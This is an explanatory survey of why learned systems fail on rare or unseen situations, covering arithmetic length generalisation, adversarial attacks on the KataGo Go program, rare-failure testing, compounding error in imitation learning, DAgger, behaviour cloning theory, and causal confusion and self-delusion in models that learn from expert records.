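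Some cases are missing from the training data altogether, such as numbers longer than any it contains. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a small standard transformer trained to add numbers of 10 to 40 digits got no sums right at 100 digits. A second version added a component that keeps a running state as it moves from column to column, and removed the usual information about each digit's position. It learned the exact carrying rule. Both versions were trained on the same sums, so the first one's failure was due to its design as well as the gap in the data.

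A learner whose design matches the rule it must learn can need very little data. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports a model with 321 parameters that applies the same local rule at every position. It trained on multiplying binary numbers of 2 to 6 bits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests. All ten training runs with 321 parameters succeeded, but only three of ten did with 81 parameters.

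Even with a suitable design, the data have to include each step of the rule. The learned adders in *NCPU* (2026) also apply one local rule at every position. When the training numbers had only two positions, no carry passed through a middle position, and accuracy fell as the test numbers got longer. With three or more positions in training, accuracy no longer depended on how much longer the test numbers were, so the networks needed examples of a carry passing through a middle position but not examples of long chains.

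The same study shows that random tests can miss rare errors. The researchers checked two 8-bit adders on all 65,536 possible pairs of numbers and found seven errors in one and six in the other. A test on 1,000 random pairs would miss all seven errors about 90% of the time. The adders work in repeated steps, and training covered at most 128 of them. When the researchers ran four adders for longer, three had only 2% to 69% of their answers still correct by step 256.

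Some arithmetic errors have little to do with rare sums. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that in a large share of language models' addition mistakes, the model either shifts the digits of one number by a few places or gets a carry wrong when a column sums to 9 or 10. Such columns are common in random sums. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes several distinct ways small networks failed, one of which was to treat the hundreds digit only as a sign that a carry had occurred. That works for the sum of two two-digit numbers, where the hundreds digit can only be 0 or 1, but not for larger numbers. Training on more two-digit sums would not correct this error, because the network's interpretation fits them as well as the correct one does.

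### Go programs that lose to unusual patterns

An opponent can seek out rare cases. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained specifically to beat it. This attacker learned to steer games towards positions where KataGo had a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then failed to defend from capture.

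The attack worked even when KataGo used up to 10 million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer and won convincingly against several superhuman programs, so the weakness was not specific to KataGo.

Ring-shaped groups of this kind rarely appear in self-play, so KataGo had little training on them. Rarity does not seem to be the whole explanation, because training on such positions did not fix the problem. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested versions of KataGo that its developers had trained this way. An attacker retrained against the December 2023 version won 65% of games. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from that attack to the training data. The researchers retrained the attacker again, and it won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 search steps per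 move. The new attack used a bigger, more oblong ring.

These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the additional training helped. But KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covers them all. An attacker reaches the remaining weak positions as often as it can, while an ordinary opponent would hardly ever reach them, so their density ratio is very large. A low failure rate in ordinary games is therefore weak evidence of how a program will do against an opponent who is looking for its mistakes.

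### How to find rare failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid robot standing, starting each episode in a random standing pose. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall. A much shorter test would probably find none and make the agent look safe.

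A network that predicts which starting poses lead to a fall could guide the tests, but training one normally requires many examples of falls. Uesato and colleagues took these from earlier versions of the agent, which fell much more often during training. The network learned to estimate the probability of a fall given the starting pose and how far training had progressed.

To find a failure, they drew many random poses, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until the agent fell. The typical humanoid fell after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. The search took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. In a driving simulator, the typical number of episodes needed to find a crash dropped from 1,000 to 5.

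The predictor does not need to give accurate probabilities for this to work. If it overestimates every risk by the same factor, it still ranks the poses correctly. However, early versions of the agent must fall for similar reasons to the final one. Rerunning the poses that had caused falls during training was less reliable. One humanoid no longer fell from any of them but could still fall from others.

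Tests that concentrate on dangerous poses overestimate how often the agent falls in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance weighting, which multiplies each result by the density ratio, the pose's frequency in ordinary use divided by its frequency in the tests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 poses is risky, and the agent falls from risky poses 1% of the time and never from the others. Random testing produces one fall per 100,000 episodes. Testing only risky poses produces one fall per 100 episodes, but each fall is weighted by 1/1,000, so the estimate is again 1 in 100,000.

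In practice, risk varies from pose to pose, and the tester has to decide how often to use each one. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if the tester picks each pose in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of its probability of causing a fall. If the tester used the probability itself, low-risk poses would come up so seldom that an occasional fall from one would get a very large weight and could distort the estimate. With the square root, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

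The method can still go wrong if the predictor overlooks a type of failure. The tester would then rarely try the poses that cause it, and would usually underestimate the overall risk. Uesato and colleagues reduced this danger by having the predictor assign higher risk estimates to poses unlike any it had trained on.

The test poses in this experiment came from the same distribution as the training poses, so a shift between training and use did not cause the falls. The agent was unreliable in a few of the situations it had trained for. The study does not establish whether those poses were hard to balance in or whether the agent had practised them too little.

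### Single tries and consistent success

Current language models also fail occasionally on tasks they can usually do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each family started from a question that at least one of five recent models got wrong at least once in four tries.

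Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When correct answers were required across repeated tries and close variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter measure is more relevant to someone who wants to automate a task without checking every result.

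The same five models got full marks when one success in four tries was enough, so a complete lack of ability does not explain these errors. Rarity in the training data may play a part, but the study did not measure how often similar questions occur there. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and additional reasoning helped much less on those questions than on text and symbolic ones. This suggests that many errors arise when the model reads the image, before it reasons about it.

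Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models had failed on them, so the questions are a selected sample. As with Uesato and colleagues' risky poses, this makes failures easier to find. But Kelly and colleagues have no density ratios to convert their results into a failure rate for ordinary use. A score of 85.8% therefore does not mean that these models fail on 14% of the easy tasks people give them.

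## What happens when an agent's mistakes lead it to situations its data never showed?

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so its mistakes can lead it to situations that are rare in its data. Suppose an agent learns to drive by imitating a skilled driver who seldom leaves the middle of the lane. Its data will contain few examples of steering back to the middle. If the agent drifts a little, it sees a view of the road that is rare in its data, and it is then more likely to steer wrongly and drift further. Researchers call this compounding error.

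### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The version that Dean Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989) trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads at many positions and angles. Each picture came with the turn that would take the van back to the road's centre, so the training data included recoveries. The trained network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but he warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network also had to learn how to return to the centre after a mistake.

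A later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes his solution. For every camera image, software made 14 extra images by shifting the view left or right in 0.25-metre steps, up to seven in each direction, and corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift. With these simulated examples of recovery, the network learned to drive from about five minutes of a person's driving, and could then drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour.

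Pomerleau also faced a second kind of selection. On a long straight stretch, the network received so many similar images that it could lose its ability to take curves. He therefore kept a store of 200 examples and replaced 15 of them each time a new image arrived. Ten of the discarded examples were those the network already predicted best, so hard cases tended to stay longer.

Shifting the image works for driving because simple geometry gives the correct steering for each new position. In many other tasks, nobody can calculate what the expert would have done after a mistake.

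### How one slip can cost the rest of a run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step have a loss between 0 and 1. Let e be the imitator's error rate on expert data, or how often it would choose a different action from the expert in the situations the expert meets.

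The chance that the imitator departs from the expert at least once during a run is at most eT, the sum of the chances at each step. Until it departs, it is in the same situations the expert would be in. Afterwards, it may be in situations that never occur in the expert's data, where the density ratio is infinite and a low e does not limit its error rate. In the worst case, the total cost of the run is then T higher than the expert's. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

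The exact figure is easy to work out for an agent that never recovers. Suppose it slips with probability e at each step and does everything wrong from its first slip onwards. It is wrong at step t if it has slipped by then, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)^t. Adding this up over all T steps gives

expected wrong steps = T − (1 − e)(1 − (1 − e)^T)/e.

With a slip rate of e = 0.001 per step and T = 1,000 steps, the agent slips at least once in 63% of runs. Averaged over all runs, it takes 368 wrong steps. An agent with the same slip rate that recovers immediately averages only one.

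| Steps in the run | Expected wrong steps, no recovery | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | The bound eT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 100,000 |

If the agent never recovers from a mistake, a run of 100 steps has about 90 times as many wrong steps as a run of 10. The growth slows in longer runs only because the agent cannot be wrong at more steps than the run contains. The taxi network trained on shortest paths came close to this worst case, since a single forced detour usually made its route fail.

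In most tasks, mistakes add less cost than this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. We can start with a run by the expert alone and hand over the steps to the imitator one at a time. Each step handed over adds at most u, and only if the imitator chooses wrongly there, so the total extra cost is at most ueT. If a good driver needs ten steps to undo any mistake, u is about 10, and the extra cost in the example is about 10 instead of 368.

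In this second bound, however, e is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, whereas in the eT² bound it is the error rate in the expert's situations. An imitator might make one error in 1,000 in the middle of the lane but err half the time at the edge of the road. An expert's ability to recover from the edge does not help an imitator that has never seen such a recovery.

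### DAgger asks the expert about the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to lower the error rate in the imitator's own situations. It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached.
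3. The learner adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains again on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

The designer can also let the expert control some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations that later policies will never reach.

The guarantee relies on regret, which is how much worse a learner did than the best fixed alternative in hindsight. In each round, the learner commits to a policy, and its loss is how much the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations it reaches. If the loss is suitably bowl-shaped, retraining on all the data makes the average regret shrink towards zero. The learned policies then do almost as well on average as the best single policy would have done in all the situations visited. At least one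 of them must do as well as the average, so it has a low error rate in the situations it reaches. If the best single policy has error rate e, this learned policy does worse than the expert by at most ueT plus a constant.

This guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. The best single policy may also have a high error rate if the learner's model is too simple to copy the expert everywhere. The guarantee also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which is reasonable for the simple linear models that Ross and colleagues used, but generally not for large neural networks.

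Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human player supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear rule that set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. The kart almost never fell after 5 rounds, and it never fell after 15. Plain imitation of the human's laps did not improve with more data. They explain that the laps were all very similar, and that the learner could not learn from them how to recover from its own errors.

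In a second game, Super Mario Bros., plain imitation often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from well before the obstacle, so the data contained no examples of what to do right next to it. DAgger collected such examples and learned to get free. Its best version, which let the expert take some of the early steps, travelled an average distance of 3,030 per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300. The version without this help averaged 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that the best version did slightly better because less of its data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

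DAgger helped less in a handwriting test, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words one letter at a time and used its guess for each letter to help identify the next. An earlier mistake changes only a small part of the input in this task, because the program still sees the image of the next letter.

DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. Fifteen rounds of the kart game required about 15,000 steering labels from a person, most of them for images from laps that the learner drove. The Mario experiment used 100,000 labels, but the expert there was a planning program that supplied them automatically. That program could also see the game's internal state, which the learner could not, and such hidden information causes other problems. The learner must also be allowed to make mistakes during training, which is harmless in a game but can be dangerous in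 a real vehicle.

### Log loss and the length of the task

For more than a decade, the eT² bound was a standard reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger over behaviour cloning, which trains on a fixed record of an expert's actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning with log loss can avoid this quadratic growth in error. In some cases, how far the learner falls short of the expert does not depend on the length of the task.

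Their simplest result concerns a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in the same situation. Suppose the learner chooses among N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own, and fits them to n recorded runs. Let R be the largest total reward that a run can earn. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

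8R × ln(2N/δ)/n.

The number of steps T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded runs and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 1.5% of the maximum reward, whether a run has 100 steps or 100,000.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. A run in which the imitator never departs from the expert has no shortfall, and any other run has a shortfall of at most R. The expected shortfall per run is therefore at most R times the chance of departing at least once, and the recorded runs are good evidence about that chance. The earlier example policy, which slips once in 1,000 steps, departs from the expert in 63% of 1,000-step runs, so the chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 20 recorded runs is about 2 in a billion. Even with a million such policies among the candidates, the chance that any of them fits all 20 runs is at most about 0.2%.

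This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given and limits how much harm it can do. Foster and colleagues ask how high that error rate can be after training on n complete runs. If mistakes are spread evenly over the runs, longer runs give more opportunities to detect a bad policy, so the error rate per step has to fall as T grows. If mistakes are concentrated in a few unusual runs, the error rate per step can stay higher, but the harm is limited to those runs.

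The result depends on several conditions:

- **The total reward has a fixed limit.** If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals T and the possible shortfall grows in proportion to T. That is still much slower than T².
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step.** A learner with a separate rule for each step has far more candidates to choose from in a long task. The logarithm of N then grows in proportion to T, and the quadratic growth returns when reward is available at every step.
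- **The expert is deterministic.** If the expert chooses partly at random, the shortfall can shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. With reward at every step, the number of runs needed to reach a fixed shortfall can grow with T². It grows only in proportion to T if no single action changes the expert's expected total by much.
- **The expert's policy is among the candidates.** If even the best candidate has error rate e on the expert's data, the shortfall can include a term of RTe, which is eT² when R equals T. Foster and colleagues prove a bound without this growth only under a stricter measure of how closely the best candidate matches the expert over whole runs.

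The last condition may explain why more laps did not help plain imitation in the kart game. A linear rule whose input is a 25-by-19-pixel image probably cannot reproduce a person's steering exactly, however many laps it trains on.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their conditions, no interactive method improves on log-loss cloning for every class of policies. Interaction can still help greatly in particular cases. In one of their examples, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the correct response to a wrong first action is simple. A cloner needs many runs to learn the rule, while DAgger needs only a few to learn the correction. In another example, one situation would reveal which policy the expert follows, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits it can identify the policy very quickly. DAgger doesn't explore this way, so it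 has no advantage in this example.

Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps in a walking simulation and an Atari game, while keeping the expert's total reward constant. The imitator's shortfall hardly changed with length in the walking task and shrank slightly in the game. It grew in a third task, in which a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer series require a more complicated policy, and the size of the expert network's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, also grew with length.

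In all these experiments the imitator had the same network design as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. This is not guaranteed when the demonstrator is a person. Language models meet some of the conditions, since they train with log loss and use the same parameters for every word. But the people who wrote their training text did not choose their words deterministically, and a model may be unable to represent those choices exactly.

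### Why continuous actions are different

The argument about whole runs assumes that an imitator can match the expert's action exactly. That is possible for a chess move or a word, but not for a steering angle, which can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner's error shrinks as its data grow, at a rate of about 1/n, but its probability of matching the expert exactly stays at zero. The learner therefore departs from the expert in every run, so the bound from the previous argument is just R, and the question becomes whether small departures stay small.

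Simchowitz and colleagues show that they may not, with a system that has a single number x as its state. The expert keeps x at zero. After a small error, the state changes according to

next x = ±1.1x + action,

where the sign is fixed but unknown to the learner. (The factor 1.1 is only an illustration, and any number above 1 will do.) The expert's data do not reveal the sign, because both versions look the same when x is zero. Suppose the learner uses the smooth rule "action = kx". If k is −1.1, the learner removes the error at once when the sign is positive. When the sign is negative, it multiplies the error by 2.2 at every step, and an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after nine steps. If k is 0, the error grows by 10% per step with either sign. No value of k makes the error shrink in both cases.

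This system is unstable, since errors grow even if the agent does nothing. The main theorem covers systems that seem much safer, where the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems that look identical in the expert's data, although each expert's policy would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth rule that copies the recorded behaviour makes errors grow in at least one of them.

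As a result, after T steps the error in use can be at least 1.05^T times the error on expert data, up to a constant and a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. The theorem applies to every method that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth policy that ignores the past and whose random noise, if any, is the same in every situation. If the system itself may be unstable, the factor is 2^T, and in the worst case no policy avoids it.

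When Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on a stable system, ordinary behaviour cloning got worse at the task during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than the cloned policy, because the system kept damping those errors.

These are worst cases. In the walking simulation that Foster and colleagues used, which also has continuous actions, the length of the task made little difference. The theorem also assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. A learner that did know could limit itself to policies that keep the system stable.

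### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

A policy that violates the theorem's restrictions can escape some of these traps. In the one-number example, the agent can work out the sign from how the state changed after its last action. It can also alternate between the two corrections, one of which will bring x to zero. A policy can also escape through action chunking, a common practice in robotics, where it chooses a sequence of actions and carries out several before observing the state again.

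*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can prevent exponential growth of errors by committing to sufficiently long sequences of actions, called chunks, if the system is stable without feedback. An imperfect policy that reacts at every step can amplify its own errors. During a chunk the policy doesn't react to them, so they have time to shrink in a stable system. In an unstable system, they would grow during the chunk instead. Many robots suit this method because a fast built-in controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy specifies, which makes the system the policy controls stable.

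For unstable systems, the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues had already proved that plain cloning works well if the expert's data are spread widely enough over the possible states. Zhang and colleagues show that it is enough to add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, so the data include the expert's responses to these deviations, much as ALVINN's shifted images provided examples of being off course. The noise can be equal in every direction, because it still disturbs the system in the directions where an imitator's errors could grow.

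This method doesn't consult the expert again after the demonstrations are complete. In a simulation of a running robot, it did about as well with large enough noise as more advanced methods that return to the expert repeatedly. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simple noise, partly because its early policies behaved so badly that their runs were of little use. But the proof assumes that the expert can bring the system back after a disturbance, and the noise mainly produces recoveries close to the expert's usual path.

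## Can a model learn what an action does by watching others choose it?

Adding noise to an expert's actions provides examples of recovery and also shows what different actions lead to in similar situations. Ordinary demonstrations may lack this contrast. If a careful driver brakes at every red light and never crashes there, a predictor can learn that red lights are safe without learning that braking makes them so.

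### When the record shows one action per situation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, state this as a proposition. Let x be the situation and a the action, and suppose that every recorded action is a fixed function of the situation, a = π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) of the outcome, and define a second predictor

h(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which ignores the action it is asked about. On every record the two give the same prediction, so they have the same loss. In the driving example, f might forecast a crash if the driver accelerates at a red light, while h forecasts no crash whatever the driver does. The record cannot favour f over h, but a planner that relies on h has no reason to brake. The proposition does not imply that a trained network will end up with h, because it may learn about untried actions from related situations.

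A second proposition shows how including both successful and failed actions in the data helps a model learn to use the action in its predictions. Suppose the data contain two records of the same situation, one with an action that succeeded and one with an action that failed. A predictor that ignores the action must assign both records the same probability of success. Its best choice is 1/2, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per record. If m such pairs occur among n records, its average loss is at least 2m/n bits, whereas a predictor that uses the action can bring its loss on the pairs close to zero. With ten pairs in 1,000 records, this minimum is only 0.02 bits, but without any pairs, ignoring the action may not increase the loss at all.

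Xu and colleagues tested robot world models, networks that predict how a scene will change in response to a robot's actions. One of them, Cosmos Policy, also outputs a rating of how well it estimated the task will turn out. The researchers gave it 484 action sequences that fail when a simulated robot carries them out, and it rated 79% of them above 0.5. Its average rating was 0.601 for these failures and 0.603 for matching sequences that succeed. In a version of the model for another robot, freezing the arms, reversing the actions or opening both grippers changed the rating by less than 0.01.

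To repair the model, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations, kept the actions up to a certain moment and altered the ones after it, for example by loosening the grip, releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. Small alterations often do no harm, so they ran every altered sequence and recorded what happened. This added 242 failures and 580 successes to the training data. After further training, the model rated 30% of the 484 failing sequences above 0.5, and the gap between its average ratings for success and failure rose to 0.282. In three other training runs, that share ended between 38% and 43%. Further training on the original data alone left it at about 80%.

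The model had already seen some failures, since 300 of the 2,000 original records were failed attempts. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained one copy on 140 new failures by the robot's own policy and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, with the same number for each task. The gap between the ratings of successful and failing actions was 0.014 in the first copy and 0.124 in the second. The policy's failures had lowered both ratings. This fits the propositions, because an altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success. But the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared beginning may not be the only cause.

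After the repair, the model underrated more of the successful sequences, giving 38% of them a rating of 0.5 or below, compared with 31% after training on the original data alone. The robot also did not perform its tasks any better. On a physical robot arm, where the model predicts video instead of a rating, it predicted video resembling success for 10 of 30 failing sequences, down from 27.

### When the expert knew something the record leaves out

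Even a record with plenty of contrast can mislead if the person choosing knew something that also affected the outcome. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this with a game in *Shaking the foundations*. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the box with the prize. A model learns from many records of these games, which show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert had been told.

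Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time. Once it sees the expert open box 1, it can infer where the prize is by Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

It therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and for the expert it is always right.

Now the model plays the game itself, by sampling an action from its predictions. It chooses effectively at random and opens box 1. If it then applies the same formula, it again concludes that the prize is in box 1. Had it opened box 2, it would have been equally sure the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The formula doesn't apply here because its factors of 1 and 0 describe how an informed expert chooses, and the model chose without that information.

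The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, written do(a), which means that something outside the recorded process set the action. The factor for how the expert chooses then drops out, and the action says nothing about where the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½,

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

The model can still learn from the outcome, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2, but it cannot learn from having chosen box 1.

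One might expect outcomes to correct the delusion over a longer game, but they may be too weak. Ortega and colleagues also consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. From these numbers we can work out how one pull by the model changes the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any one of the others:

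| Result of the pull | Own choice counted as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The arm pays | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| The arm does not pay | odds × 2 | odds × 1/3 |

An expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while the best arm is a third as likely as any other to pay nothing. A model that counts its own choices as expert evidence therefore doubles the odds that an arm is the best each time it pulls the arm and gets nothing. If it starts at 20% for each arm, four unpaid pulls of one arm raise that arm's probability to 80%. The correct figure is 0.3%.

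Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each method, with 20 pulls per run. When the model treated choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of them, it pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and received five rewards in the whole run. In all three runs where it treated choices as interventions, the model tried several arms and moved towards the best one.

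Language models can make a similar mistake, because each word they write becomes part of the text from which they predict the next. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then write as if Maxwell were the author. The effect should be small when the rest of the text makes the facts clear.

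An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows how strongly a model can respond to text within its own reasoning. The researchers inserted a sentence claiming that a second look at the puzzle had shown the model's second-choice move to be correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its original choice had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 95%. A comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicated that the inserted sentence's content mattered more than the added length. This is only an indirect test of self-delusion, because the researchers wrote the sentence and a real second look would have been a good reason to switch.

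### Two ways to remove the delusion

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The learner predicts the expert's next action, samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what it would have done. The learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action, and the game continues from the learner's action. In the box game, the learner would see the frogs that its own guesses uncover. With enough training, its predictions take account of past observations but treat its own past actions as interventions.

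DAgger also consults an expert during training, but it does so to correct compounding error. It would help less if the learner could predict the expert's action probabilities exactly. When the expert knows something the learner can't observe, the learner needs the expert's answers no matter how large the dataset or how flexible the model.

A fixed record cannot replace the expert here. If the record shows the expert opening box 2 but the learner opens box 1, the record does not show what the learner would have found. Using a record in which the expert opened box 1 does not help, because the prize was always in box 1 in those games. Even a record of every possible game would never show the expert finding a frog. According to Ortega and colleagues, learning to act from such a record requires assumptions about what the hidden factor might be. If the observations reveal the hidden factor, the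 problem disappears, because the expert's choice then adds no information.

Douglas and colleagues removed most of a model's delusion without an expert, by training the model on its own attempts. In their padlock game, a player flips 15 switches, one per turn, to match a secret code. The first ten settings of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they always open the lock. A small transformer trained on these games learned to predict that it would always open the lock too, although it could not infer the last five settings.

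Further training on the model's own games, labelled by whether the lock had opened, reduced one measure of its forecast error from 1.39 to 0.18. The rate at which it found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the last five settings were still hidden. A model trained only on random play found the code 0.05% of the time, so the first model had learned a great deal about how to play from the expert games, even though they misled it about the results.

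### When an extra input misleads an imitator

An imitator can go wrong because it lacks an input that the expert had, as in the box game, or because it has an input that the expert did not use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the light can predict braking very well from it. But when the network drives, it brakes only if the light is already on, and the light comes on only if it brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the road, and drives better.

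The same pattern appears in earlier results from a realistic driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. But when driving in the simulator, it covered about half the distance and had about twice as many collisions as the other network. Past positions reveal the driver's previous action, and in recorded driving the next action is usually the same, so a network can predict well by repeating it.

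As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then find the right subset to hide by asking the expert about situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or by trying subsets out and comparing the rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan's group demonstrated this method on simplified tasks to which they had added a misleading input. It offers a narrower method for imitators that repeat the previous action.

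The problem persists in robotics. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning", though they note that some researchers attribute it to covariate shift instead. They train a small module to correct a large robot model. When a person takes over the controls, the module learns the difference between the person's action h and the model's intended action b. If the module receives b as an input, it can guess h and subtract b. Adding the result to b cancels the large model's contribution, so the small module has to learn the whole task from a few corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that training the module with b as an input is equivalent to plain imitation of the person, so they withhold b. With two hours of human data, success at plugging a connector into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%.

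### Asking what successful agents do

Another way to get good actions from a predictor of mixed behaviour is to ask it what successful agents do. Suppose 1,000 agents each try to turn $1,000 into $10,000. Five of them invest carefully and the rest buy lottery tickets:

| Strategy | Agents | Successes | Success rate | Share of all successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful investment | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10% |
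| Lottery tickets | 995 | 45 | 4.5% | 90% |

A perfect predictor, asked what a successful agent did, answers "lottery tickets" with 90% probability. The answer is correct, but the agent needs to know which strategy makes success likely. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success).

Lottery tickets score higher because so many agents buy them. Dividing the predictor's answer by P(action) removes this effect. It gives 0.90/0.995, or about 0.9, for lottery tickets and 0.10/0.005, or 20, for investment, so investment now scores about 22 times higher. This works only if no hidden factor influenced both the choice and the result. In the box game, it would still give each box a 100% chance of containing the prize.

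Copying successful agents is still better than copying everyone. An agent that invests 10% of the time and otherwise buys lottery tickets succeeds about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the original group. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) concludes more generally that conditioning on success is a cautious improvement when the definition of success matches the real objective. The method's main weakness in that case is that it changes behaviour too little when actions only slightly affect success.

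Some sequence models use this kind of conditioning. The Decision Transformer (2021) learns from records of situations, actions and returns, where a return is the total reward from that point on. To use it, a designer enters a desired return, and the program takes the action the model predicts. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that such models fail in a simple gambling task even with infinite data, because a high return in the record may be due to chance.

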